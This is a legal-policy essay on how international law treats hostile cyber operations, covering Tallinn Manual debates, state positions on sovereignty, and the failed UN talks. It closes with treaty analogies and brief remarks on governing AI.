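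The majority's line is easy to apply after an operation but harder to apply beforehand. The same malware might force one operator to buy new controllers, while another with better backups would only have to reload some software. An attacker may not know in advance which kind of operator the target is, and therefore whether the operation would be an "attack". The line also excludes some very disruptive operations. The experts discussed blocking email throughout a country without damaging the system that carries it. Most concluded that the law did not yet treat this as an attack, though a minority expected states to do so if it happened in a war.

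The experts also divided over whether computer data is an "object". If it is, civilian data is protected as a civilian object, and a military may not simply delete a country's land registry. If it isn't, the registry has much less protection, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* explains. The majority excluded data, reasoning that an object is ordinarily visible and tangible (CCDCOE, *Military objectives*). Mačák, in *Military Objectives 2.0*, called this view an emerging orthodoxy and argued that the law should treat computer data as an object. Schmitt (2015) defended the majority in reply.

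The split is narrower in practice than in principle, because even the majority protected data when its loss causes harm elsewhere. If someone alters a patient's medical record to injure her, she is the object of the attack whether or not the database is. The experts disagreed about data whose loss physically hurts nobody and disables no equipment. A deleted land registry is one example, although the owners might spend years proving what they own.

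Governments have not settled either issue. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, count 36 states that had published national positions by the end of 2025, and 32 of them interpret humanitarian law. Some limit the definition of an attack to physical harm and generally exclude data as an object. Others include loss of function and protect essential civilian data, though "essential" would need its own definition. Some want further study.

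### Is sovereignty a rule?

The second group had more trouble with peacetime operations, most of which fall far below the use of force. Rule 66 prohibits a state from intervening by cyber means in another state's internal or external affairs. Intervention requires coercion over a matter that the victim state may decide freely, and the standard example is altering the recorded votes in an election. But *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning* (Wheatley, 2023) points out that lawyers often think of coercion as making a victim do something knowingly and unwillingly. This is hard to apply to a government that never finds out about the altered votes, which is partly why lawyers turned to sovereignty.

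Rule 4 gives two grounds for a violation, one of which is infringement of territorial integrity. An agent who enters another country and plugs a drive carrying malware into a computer there violates that country's sovereignty. For operations from abroad, the experts reasoned by analogy from physical effects. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and the manual's managing editor, Vihul, report that the experts agreed an operation is a violation if the victim has to make physical repairs, such as replacing hard drives. Their example is the 2014 operation against Sony Pictures, which reportedly destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers at the studio's main site. If a state was responsible, it violated American sovereignty.

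The other ground is interference with functions that belong to government, such as elections, taxation or defence, and it requires no physical damage. It could cover the hospital that loses its patient records, since the commentary mentions interference with the delivery of social services. It is unclear which functions count beyond the obvious ones.

The experts did not agree on whether an operation violates territorial integrity if it causes no damage requiring physical repair. Schmitt writes in Just Security that some of them would have counted deleting data without further consequences, planting malware, installing a back door, or causing a temporary but significant outage. He also says a majority agreed that lasting loss of function counts, while Spector, another of the experts, says in *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* that all of them accepted at least some such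 cases.

In 2017 Corn and Taylor challenged the rule itself, arguing in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* that sovereignty is a principle from which states derive rules and that nobody can breach it on its own. Corn was then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command and Taylor was a former Pentagon lawyer, though both wrote in a personal capacity. They started from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, under which nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. Anyone who asserts a prohibition must therefore show that states have accepted it, and Corn and Taylor found too little evidence of that below the level of intervention. They also observed that states apply very different rules in different places. Aircraft need permission to enter foreign airspace, ships may often pass through foreign waters without it, and satellites may orbit above any country. If sovereignty were a single rule with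 the same content everywhere, these regimes should be more alike. Corn and Taylor were also concerned about operations against the Islamic State group, which used servers in countries far from any battlefield.

Schmitt and Vihul replied with court cases, including Corfu Channel, in which the International Court of Justice found that British minesweeping in Albanian waters violated Albania's sovereignty, without also finding an unlawful intervention or use of force. Corn and Taylor had said that such cases involved a substantial military presence or the control of territory. Schmitt and Vihul answered that the Court would have had no reason to find a separate violation if sovereignty were only a background principle. They also accused Corn and Taylor of inconsistency for writing that states conducting cyber operations should take sovereignty into account while denying that it legally restrained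 those states.

Spector added nonviolent examples, such as unarmed overflights, or police officers who question a witness abroad without permission. The act need not take place inside the other country. Chatham House gives the case of FBI agents who telephone bankers in Switzerland and make them complete a questionnaire under threat of a subpoena. The agents never leave the United States, but they exercise police powers that belong to Switzerland.

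Wheatley's review of the evidence is less favourable to the manual. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Vihul's longer reply, surveys state practice, but he counts only five occasions in it, outside cyberspace, on which states expressly invoked the sovereignty rule against each other. He also cites two studies of cyber incidents, neither of which found a victim that had complained of a breach of such a rule. The governments that blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware and Russia for NotPetya did not mention a sovereignty rule either. Wheatley still concludes that a rule exists, because it follows logically from what it means to be a sovereign state, but he gives it a narrower scope. It covers operations on another state's territory and remote operations that exercise governmental authority there, such as gathering evidence for the police, but not hacking an election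 from abroad.

Wheatley's conclusion fits the evidence better than either extreme. The court cases make it hard to deny that a rule exists, but they involve ships, channels and aircraft, and they don't show that a remote intrusion violates that rule if it forces someone to replace a hard drive. Even Jensen, who had joined the unanimous vote on Rule 4, wrote in 2017 that sovereignty is a principle whose application depends on the domain and what states need in practice.

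Both positions have drawbacks for a government. If a minor cyber operation breaks no rule, the victim may respond in kind, because its own operation would be equally lawful. This is little help to a state that cannot hack back. If the operation is a breach, Schmitt notes, such a state could respond by suspending the attacker's landing rights under an aviation treaty. A state therefore has reason to prefer the principle if it expects mainly to attack, and the rule if it expects mainly to be a victim.

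### The British, French, African and European positions

The United Kingdom is the clearest opponent of treating sovereignty as a separate rule. Its attorney general took that position in 2018. Terry, in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, reports that Britain had to add a reservation in 2020 when NATO members described sovereignty as a rule in their doctrine for cyber operations. The American position is less clear. Wheatley classes the United States with Britain, but Terry notes that officials under President Obama treated violations of sovereignty as unlawful, and that the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 only that his view had similarities with the British one. France takes the position furthest from Britain's, since it requires no minimum level of harm for a violation.

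By 2023 Wheatley could list eighteen states that believed respect for sovereignty was an obligation, including China, Iran, Canada and nine members of the European Union. Most states had expressed no view. The balance changed in 2024, when the African Union published a common position in the name of its 55 member states that treats it as an obligation, and the European Union and its members issued a declaration in November that does the same. The EU's members still differ over how much harm a violation requires. Terry lists Germany, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic among the states that support some minimum, in contrast to France.

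The African Union holds that a state violates another's sovereignty if it obtains data from servers there without permission, even if the intrusion causes no harm and nobody notices. Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a private company's server, copies some files, plants dormant malware, encrypts the files for a day and finally ruins the hard drives. The African Union would find a violation as soon as the service copied the files. The Tallinn experts agreed that spying is not a violation in itself. They reached no consensus on the malware or the one-day outage, and agreed on a violation only when someone had to replace the drives.

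Terry defends the African view by comparing it with older law. An aircraft that enters foreign airspace without permission violates sovereignty even if it does no damage, as American officials maintained when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. An exception for cyber spying would need both widespread practice and a belief among states that the practice is lawful. Cyber spying is widespread, but the states that do it rarely claim a right to. Schmitt and Vihul make a similar point about agents who spy in person on foreign soil, so the manual's editors accept part of the argument.

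The comparison with aircraft is inconclusive because aviation has its own strict treaty. A comparison with ships passing through coastal waters could support a more permissive answer. Terry's claim that China and Russia also reject a minimum level of harm is even weaker. He infers it from their objection to a treaty clause that lets one state access computer data in another without that state's consent. That clause is part of a cybercrime treaty, and the Tallinn experts would also find a violation if foreign police usurped another government's functions. Their objection to the clause therefore doesn't show what China and Russia think about ordinary spying, which both conduct on a large scale.

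The African Union's approach helps someone drafting a prohibition because an investigator can look for evidence of unauthorised entry without deciding how long an outage must last. But each act of routine spying would entitle the victim to proportionate countermeasures, and a state that spies on its neighbours while denouncing their spying would find it hard to object to those countermeasures. The manual's approach is closer to what governments tolerate, but its experts could not agree about the most common harmful operations.

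### A mostly Western group

Critics complained that Western lawyers had written the first manual, and indeed every expert listed in 2013 worked for an institution in Europe, North America or Australia, several of them for armed forces or military colleges. The second group also included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. The Dutch government invited states to comment on the drafts. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* describes one meeting attended by legal advisers from more than 35 states. According to Jensen, more than fifty states eventually took part, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

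These changes address the criticism better for sovereignty than for force. The broader second group wrote the peacetime rules, but the first group remained responsible for the rules on force, self-defence and wartime attacks. Those rules contain the definitions on which governments are most divided.

Consulting states also did not amount to getting their consent. The meetings were unofficial and confidential, and the experts were free to ignore what they heard. Schmitt recalls no meaningful objection, with minor exceptions, to treating sovereignty as a rule, but the British attorney general publicly rejected that view about a year after the book appeared. Governments may have many reasons to stay quiet about a draft that will not bind them, so their lack of objection is poor evidence of what they believed.

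Published positions are better evidence, though they have had a similar bias. The vast majority have come from the Global North, according to Talita Dias, who co-wrote a handbook for governments preparing such positions and is quoted in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*. The African Union's statement matters partly for that reason, since it puts 55 states on record, many of which had never published a view of their own. Those states disagree with the manual on spying.

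A third edition is meant to take account of such statements. CCDCOE launched the project and in 2021 invited experts worldwide to suggest changes to the rules and commentary based on state practice. The University of Reading announced that Schmitt would direct the project again and share the general editorship. The 2017 edition is still the latest, and its commentary on sovereignty predates the British, French, African Union and EU statements.

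## Why would states not fix the line for a hostile cyber act?

Participants and outside observers have offered five explanations for why states never agreed how serious a cyber operation must be to count as force or an armed attack. A defined line might license retaliation. An unclear line might suit the states that run cyber operations. Any line might be useless while nobody can prove who carried out an operation. Governments might have wanted to forbid different things, or a few of them might have blocked an agreement among the rest. All five explanations could be partly true, but they predict different behaviour, so the record of the talks helps to show how well each one fits.

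### A licence to retaliate

If governments feared retaliation, they should have accepted rules that restrain an attacker and resisted language that entitles a victim to respond. The 2017 talks roughly fit this. Cuba and Russia reaffirmed that international law applies to computer networks but would not name self-defence or countermeasures. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, traces the Russian and Chinese position to Serbia in the 1990s and Iraq in 2003, where both governments think the United States used force without international approval. It quotes a Chinese negotiator as saying in 2015 that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defence. Fear of retaliation explains the dispute over humanitarian law less well, because that law restrains both sides and gives a victim no right to respond.

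Weaker states have a further reason to dislike countermeasures. As another article in The Cipher Brief points out, a weak state can rarely push a strong one back into compliance by suspending its own obligations. A strong state can do this to a weak one, so the right to take countermeasures mainly benefits strong states, even though both hold it equally.

States accused of hacking might also fear reprisals. Segal, in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock* (2017), argues that Moscow would not support a discussion of countermeasures after the hack of the Democratic National Committee, because countermeasures might include American reprisals. But objecting states kept any mention of Article 51 out of the 2015 report before that hack became public, so the hack cannot have started the opposition.

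In September 2011 Russia published a draft treaty, which the website Interkomitet reproduces as *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security*. The draft gives each party an "inalienable right to self-defense" against aggressive actions in the information space, provided that the source "can be reliably located" and the response is appropriate. Russia was therefore willing to include the right in a treaty on its own conditions. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023), Russia submitted a new outline in May 2023 with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. That outline, the *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, contains no clause on self-defence. The omission fits the fear of retaliation, since many governments had by then publicly accused Russia of cyberattacks,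 but an outline may simply leave out what a full treaty would contain.

Fear of retaliation explains the refusal to name these rights better than it explains the refusal to define a threshold. A government that expects reprisals should want a high threshold in writing, since without one each victim decides for itself what counts as an armed attack. Cuba might have been safer with such a text than without one. The objectors could answer that a powerful victim would interpret any wording to suit itself, as the Chinese negotiator's remark implies.

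### Evidence and technical attribution

Russia's condition that the source be "reliably located" concerns technical attribution, which means using evidence to find out who carried out an operation. The 2023 outline goes further than the 2011 draft by ruling out "unsubstantiated accusations", particularly as grounds for sanctions, and ruling out blaming a state solely because an operation came from its territory or equipment. It also calls for a UN mechanism to verify compliance. Russia cites the expert reports of 2015 and 2021 in support. Under those non-binding reports, accusers are expected to have evidence, and the treaty would oblige them to have it.

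Just Security replied in 2017 that this kind of argument confuses a factual difficulty with a legal question. A criminal code can define murder even if the police often fail to find the murderer. The law also already puts much of the risk of error on the state that responds. A state must act as a reasonable state would before it uses force in self-defence, and a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law even if its mistake was reasonable.

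If attribution had been the main obstacle, states should have been able to agree on what counts as a serious operation and then argue about proof. They failed to agree in 2025, even though the test for force that they dropped did not depend on knowing the attacker. In the hospital example, the number of patients who die is the same whichever government stopped the ventilators.

The evidence problem mainly affects who could use the line. The Cipher Brief observes that few countries can trace an attack as well as the United States can, and that some would not take American assertions on faith. The United States and Britain do not want to reveal intelligence sources and methods. The article therefore calls proposals for an attribution agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency "nonsensical". Without such an agency or a duty to show evidence, a handful of intelligence services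 could invoke a defined line and other governments would have to trust them. This makes the fear of retaliation more reasonable, but it is not a separate reason why states could not write a definition.

### The states that run the operations

States with strong cyber forces might prefer a vague line because it restricts them less. If so, they would probably resist precise wording while weaker states ask for it. The Cipher Brief reports roughly this pattern. Smaller countries called for greater precision and like the Tallinn Manual, while the United States, Russia and China all dislike it. According to the article, no state was ready to accept limits on its own activities. Chinese officials said privately that they were reluctant to commit to how the law applies because China was not yet on a par with the United States. A government that expects to catch up has a reason to wait, since an early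 agreement might limit abilities it is still building.

Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Cuba was the most outspoken objector in 2017, and Just Security cites it as an example of a state without the technical means to trace attacks reliably. Britain has substantial cyber forces, yet it supported the 2025 test for force.

The British position makes more sense given what each line would prohibit. Few British operations presumably have effects comparable to a bombing, so a definition of force would barely restrict Britain. A rule on sovereignty could prohibit ordinary intrusions, and Britain denies that such a rule exists. The United States was also selective. In 2017 it wanted explicit statements about lawful responses, but Grigsby (2017) notes in *The Year in Review* that it had long resisted treaties on cyberspace. Brazil had just suggested a legal framework that would ban the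 first use of offensive cyber operations and the deliberate planting of vulnerabilities in supply chains. Capable states seem willing to accept a line well above their services' everyday operations, but they object to one that would prohibit those operations.

Pre-positioning, which means planting access to another state's critical infrastructure for later use, is a good example because it does no immediate damage and is useful to any military that expects a war. In February 2025 the American delegation condemned China for doing this in the United States and elsewhere. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* quotes China's reply, which asked the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same. The Americans wanted the UN report to mention pre-positioning as a threat, but that would not have committed them to a ban.

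### Damage to systems or harmful information

Russia and China also wanted to forbid more than damage to computers. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces their proposals to principles that Russia sent to the UN in 1999, which listed "unauthorized transboundary influence through information" as a threat. These ideas made little progress at the UN, so Russia developed them in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body that it founded with China and four Central Asian states. The members adopted an information security agreement in 2009 and then took a shorter version to the UN.

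The ambassadors of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted that version as a voluntary code of conduct in *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011). Participating states would pledge not to use information technology for "hostile activities or acts of aggression" and not to spread "information weapons". The code defines none of these terms. States would also cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Even an accurate news report about corruption could undermine a country's stability.

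The sponsors revised the code in January 2015, when Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them. The first version made freedom of information subject to national law. McKune found that the second version cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those freedoms, but concentrated on the restrictions the treaty permits. It also left out privacy. The expert group that reported later that year only "noted" the proposal, according to a text in the Cyber Policy Portal.

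The governments that wanted a new treaty did not offer a threshold either. Russia's 2011 draft treaty defines "information warfare" as a conflict between states in which the aims include damaging information systems, undermining political and economic systems, running "mass psychological campaigns" and forcing a government into decisions that favour its opponents. An "information weapon" is any technology, means or method intended for such warfare, so a television station could be a weapon if its owner intended it for a psychological campaign. The draft declares aggressive information warfare a crime against international peace, but it sets no level of damage or destabilisation at which information warfare becomes aggressive.

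Giles (2012) writes in *Russia's Public Stance on Cyberspace Issues* that the Russian authorities see content itself as a threat, while Western governments worry about hostile code and generally discount hostile content. Giles points out that, under the draft's duty to prevent "destructive information action" from a state's territory, a government would have to make sure that its citizens publish nothing that offends another party to the treaty, or face accusations of permitting hostile activity. Few democracies could accept this. Cuba shares Russia and China's concern about content, and its Ministry of Communications wants states to prohibit media campaigns of disinformation against sovereign governments.

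This disagreement largely explains why there is no cyber treaty, but it explains less about the threshold for force. If content had been the only obstacle, states should have agreed on rules limited to damage. They did agree on one in 2015, the voluntary norm on critical infrastructure, which Russia copied almost word for word into its 2023 outline. But Russia, Cuba and Iran opposed the 2025 sentence on force even though it did not concern content. Their reason may have been tactical, because each clarification of existing law weakens the argument that states need a new treaty. That would not explain why Israel, which did not want a treaty, also opposed the sentence.

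### Consensus and the two accounts of 2017

Because the talks required consensus, any of these governments could block a text. Grigsby describes two accounts of how the 2017 talks failed, which differ over how much that power mattered. In one account, the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the report and were close to a deal when Cuba refused at the last minute. In the other, failure was inevitable because China, Russia and the United States had irreconcilable views of cyberspace as a place of conflict.

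The chairman's testimony supports parts of both. The United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017) records Karsten Geier's October 2017 briefing to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. He described "significant convergence" on threats, voluntary norms, confidence-building and help for poorer states. The experts had suggested templates for assessing how severe an incident was and procedures for one state to notify another. But "deep divisions" remained over international law and over what should follow from the group's work. Geier kept trying to reach agreement for weeks after the last session and proposed terms for an extra informal meeting. The "overwhelming majority" of experts could accept the terms, but not all.

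So a few states did prevent a report that most of the group would have accepted. But Markoff, the American expert, said at the close of the June session that the final draft did not deal adequately with the disputed law. Even if Cuba had accepted that draft, the Americans might have refused it as too weak. Her statement came before Geier's later terms, so it does not show whether she would have accepted those.

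The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the 95 percent figure refers to the amount of text, because a report can be nearly finished by length while the unresolved paragraph contains the main dispute. Agreement on that paragraph would not have fixed a threshold, since the dispute was over whether to name the right of self-defence. The sixth expert group later agreed to name humanitarian law, so the aims of 2017 could be reconciled on that point, though the group still did not name self-defence.

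The consensus rule also cannot explain why some UN groups failed, because others succeeded under it. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations pointed out that both groups that finished in 2021 adopted their reports by consensus. The rule determines what happens when governments disagree, but it does not cause the disagreement. Delerue doubted that replacing consensus with majority voting would help much. Critics would call a vote by 25 governments unrepresentative, while seeking the widest possible agreement may leave the result with no substance. A majority could have published a definition in 2017 or 2025, but the outvoted governments, including some that the definition was most meant to restrain, would have continued to reject it.

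The Tallinn Manual's experts served in a personal capacity, worked on law rather than diplomacy, and could record their disagreements. They still disagreed about how to treat disruption of stock exchanges, loss of data, and machines that stop working without physical damage. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from deciding which kinds of harm are comparable to a bombing, and that difficulty would remain even if every government negotiated in good faith.

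### Operations just below the line

A government might leave the line unclear so that an attacker can't be sure how much harm it can do without crossing it. Suppose a treaty counted a power cut as an armed attack only if it lasted more than 24 hours. An attacker could cut the power for 23 hours, and the victim would find it harder to claim self-defence than if the treaty had given no number.

Markoff argued that a report would fail to deter hostile cyber acts if it did not set out lawful responses to them. Earlier attacks give her some support. Segal lists the WannaCry ransomware, which reached 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, and the blackouts in Kyiv in 2015 and 2016. States had published no threshold, and the uncertainty did not prevent these attacks. It may have prevented worse ones, but nobody can observe the attacks that a government decided against.

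The danger also depends on how the drafters word the line. An attacker can plan an operation to fall just below a number, but would find this much harder with a standard like "scale and effects". A treaty could also count related operations together, as the Tallinn experts did. And an operation below the threshold for armed attack may still be an unlawful use of force or intervention, so the 23-hour power cut is not necessarily permitted. The argument against a published line is therefore strong against a single numerical threshold but fairly weak against a set of rules with different consequences.

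### Ambiguity as the price of agreement

Some participants deny that the talks failed. Tikk advised the Estonian expert in three of the expert groups, and Kerttunen advised the Finnish expert in the fifth. In *Parabasis*, Tikk and Kerttunen (2018) argue that the groups never had a real prospect of settling acute questions of hard security, and that a meeting without consensus can be as valuable as one with it. In their view, the 2017 outcome showed that states did not agree on the nature of the threat and felt no real urgency about it. They also argue that the earlier reports gave governments practical advice that would solve most cybersecurity problems if governments followed it.

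The Cipher Brief argues that "precision is the enemy of agreement". By its account, the 2015 group also nearly failed over international law, and its successor failed because of the desire for a detailed text. The two outcomes fit this argument well. The 2015 experts used indirect wording and obtained eleven norms, while the 2017 experts tried to be explicit and lost the severity templates and notification procedures along with the disputed paragraph. In 2025 states dropped the test for force and obtained a permanent forum. RUSI's contributors add that UN texts gain influence as later documents refer to them. After an attack on Costa Rica's government, states put ransomware into their 2023 report, which gave later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

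But ambiguous wording can leave governments with different ideas of what they agreed. Just Security reads the 2015 report's statement that the Charter applies "in its entirety" as an implied endorsement of self-defence. One government's later submission, in the Cyber Policy Portal, stressed that the report had not endorsed treating cyberattacks as comparable to armed attacks. Both readings are defensible, but they would lead to very different advice for the victim of a serious attack. Ambiguity also makes it easier to maintain that accountability for peacetime attacks on critical infrastructure depends on a new binding agreement, as Russia and Iran did in March 2023, according to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025).

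Geier warned in 2017 that states were not helping themselves by "papering over" their divisions. Tikk and Kerttunen shared some of his concern and found the carefully worded consensus on hard questions more alarming than the lack of a report. Ambiguity seems to have been worthwhile for the norms and the contact directory, which work without a threshold. For self-defence, it mostly postponed the argument about the threshold until after an attack, when governments will have less time and more reason to distrust each other.

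### Which explanations apply to AI

The dispute over content would carry over to AI most directly, because generative models produce text and images. A government that sees destabilising information as an attack will presumably want a ban on model misuse to cover propaganda, and many democracies will refuse. States also benefit from an unclear line in AI, as they do in cyber. Those with leading AI developers may resist limits on what those developers already do, and those that lag behind may resist limits on what they hope to build, as Chinese officials did over cyber capabilities. RUSI's contributors report that proposals for new UN norms on AI had already exposed divisions.

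Fear of retaliation would depend on what an agreement allows after a breach. It would be strong if the agreement classified some uses of AI as armed attacks, and weaker if it only required states to report accidents, though a state that broke a binding duty to report could still face countermeasures. Whether states need consensus depends on the forum. The UN talks on autonomous weapons also work by consensus, but states could negotiate other AI rules in a smaller group. That would leave out governments whose conduct they want to restrain.

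Technical attribution is mainly a problem in cyber operations. When an AI system fails in a hospital or a power station, investigators usually know who ran it and can find out who built it, so the harder question is whether the government will share what it learns. If someone uses an AI system to break into a foreign network, attribution is as hard as in any other cyber operation.

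## How have other treaties banned conduct without an agreed threshold?

States have often restrained conduct without agreeing how much of it, or how much harm from it, is too much. Some treaties forbid a purpose, and others ban an act completely without defining it. Drafters have also let a political body or national courts decide whether a violation occurred, listed particular manoeuvres, or required a report whether or not anyone was at fault. Governments have usually gone on to argue about whatever replaced the threshold.

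### Forbidding a purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose and sets no limit in grams. Under Article I, quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, states agree never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins unless their type and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters could not ban dangerous germs outright, because a laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines has to keep some anthrax. A few vials are easy to justify for vaccine research but several tonnes are not, so the quantity is evidence of the purpose.

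A second clause, which the National Academies reprint, bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and contains no exception for defensive research. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. American officials considered the work lawful because its purpose was defensive, while critics argued that a bomblet is a weapon regardless of who builds it. The wording supports either reading, because the Soviet design had a hostile purpose even if the CIA's copy had a defensive one.

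The Soviet Union committed a much clearer breach by expanding a secret weapons programme after it joined the convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A precise limit would not have helped, because anthrax produced for weapons fails any version of the test. The convention now has 189 parties, according to UNODA, but no inspectors. Negotiators tried to add them, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

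The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines a similar test of purpose with inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article II defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and their types and quantities must fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A tank of chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it over a town.

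The convention does contain figures, but they don't mark where the ban begins. For example, its definition of a weapons production facility leaves out some plants that can make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals. Its lists of chemicals exist only to guide verification. The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, which Britain blamed on Russian military intelligence, belonged to the Novichok family. That family was not on the lists, but the agent's purpose still made it a chemical weapon.

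The permitted purposes have caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. The parties did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that using such aerosols is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

### Forbidding the act completely

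The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Its negotiators refused to exempt peaceful explosions, although China wanted for a long time to keep that option. According to *Article I*, a State Department analysis republished by the Federation of American Scientists, they refused because any nuclear explosion can have military benefits, so a state could test weapons and claim that the explosion was peaceful.

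The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to Goldblat (1997), this gap led to a dispute over hydronuclear experiments, which release small amounts of nuclear energy. The Clinton administration had decided against a one-kiloton threshold in 1993, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But the administration then treated "zero" as anything up to the force of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, the yield it allowed in certain safety tests. France and Britain wanted an exemption for safety tests in exceptional circumstances. China wanted to ban any test that "releases nuclear energy", which the Acronym Institute attributes to a fear that China lacked the technology for very small tests. As in the cyber talks, governments preferred limits that suited their own capabilities.

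In August 1995, President Clinton proposed a true zero-yield Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Based on the negotiating record, the Arms Control Association reads the treaty as covering every explosion with a yield above zero. The United States chose not to define "explosion" because it thought a definition unnecessary and probably problematic. Even a complete ban needed some limits on what it covered, since reactors and laser fusion experiments also release nuclear energy. The State Department's analysis lists these among the activities that are not explosions. According to the same analysis, negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because preparations were too hard to define and verify.

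According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover tests that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a subcritical experiment, each splitting atom causes on average less than one further split, so the reaction dies out. In a supercritical experiment, the reaction grows, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) considers such an experiment a violation however small the yield.

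Outsiders can hardly distinguish these experiments from a distance. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably carried out very low-yield tests. When a reporter pressed him, he said only that Russia had the "capability", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019). The European Leadership Network notes that a Russian deputy foreign minister denied departing from the treaty but did not clearly explain what he thought it required. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that states can call some activities "experiments" instead of "tests".

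In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, reports that the test ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart, but the network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated the events at between 3 and 15 tonnes and could not rule out small earthquakes. States make the final judgement themselves. They could request an on-site inspection if the treaty were in force, but that requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States and China. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia and China deny having tested, and that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

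The missing definition matters for the accusation against Russia but hardly for the one against China, where the dispute is about whether a nuclear explosion happened. An explosion of even three tonnes would break the ban under any current reading. A higher limit would have been easier to monitor, but it would have permitted small tests and might not have ended the accusations. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, American officials relied on uncertain estimates and spent years accusing the Soviets of exceeding the cap.

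### Listing examples and leaving the verdict to a body

In its 1974 Definition of Aggression, the UN General Assembly defined aggression broadly as the use of armed force by one state against another in breach of the Charter. It then gave a non-exhaustive list of examples, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. Whoever uses force first is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Security Council may decide otherwise, for instance if the acts or their consequences "are not of sufficient gravity". The Assembly did not specify how much gravity is sufficient, leaving that judgement to the Council.

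The list of acts of aggression has been useful to courts. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice relied on its passage about armed bands to decide what counts as an armed attack. The Security Council has applied the list much less reliably. In 1990 it called Iraq's invasion of Kuwait a "breach of international peace and security" and avoided the word aggression, although invasion is the first example on the list. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly then voted 141 to 5 to condemn the invasion as aggression, but its resolution was not binding.

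In 2010, when states defined aggression as a crime for which the International Criminal Court can try individual leaders, they copied the 1974 list and added a requirement that the act "by its character, gravity and scale, constitutes a manifest violation" of the Charter. They agreed that none of the three factors is enough alone. Because the violation must be manifest, judges can convict in obvious cases without settling borderline ones, such as a brief border clash or a disputed humanitarian intervention. An attack on the ventilators of a single hospital would probably be too small in scale, even if it was a use of force.

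The filter does not settle who decides. The Court's jurisdiction over aggression began in 2018, but it excludes nationals of states that have not joined the Court, unless the Security Council refers the case. Russia has not joined and can veto a referral. Ukraine and the Council of Europe therefore agreed in June 2025 to set up a separate tribunal.

### Making the act a crime at home

A treaty can also require states to punish individuals, which avoids the question of what states may do to one another. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, requires parties to criminalise intentional access to "the whole or any part of a computer system without right", with no minimum damage. Parties must also criminalise the deletion or alteration of data, but each may reserve the right to require "serious harm". They must also punish the "serious hindering"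 of a computer system, a phrase the treaty does not define. One country can therefore prosecute somebody for deleting a single file while another prosecutes only deletions that cause serious harm, and the two can still cooperate on the worst cases.

The convention defines banned hacking tools by their purpose. It covers programs "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" these offences, if the person who makes or sells them intends that use. It exempts authorised security testing. A general-purpose AI model would be hard to fit into this clause because its developers do not design it primarily for crime.

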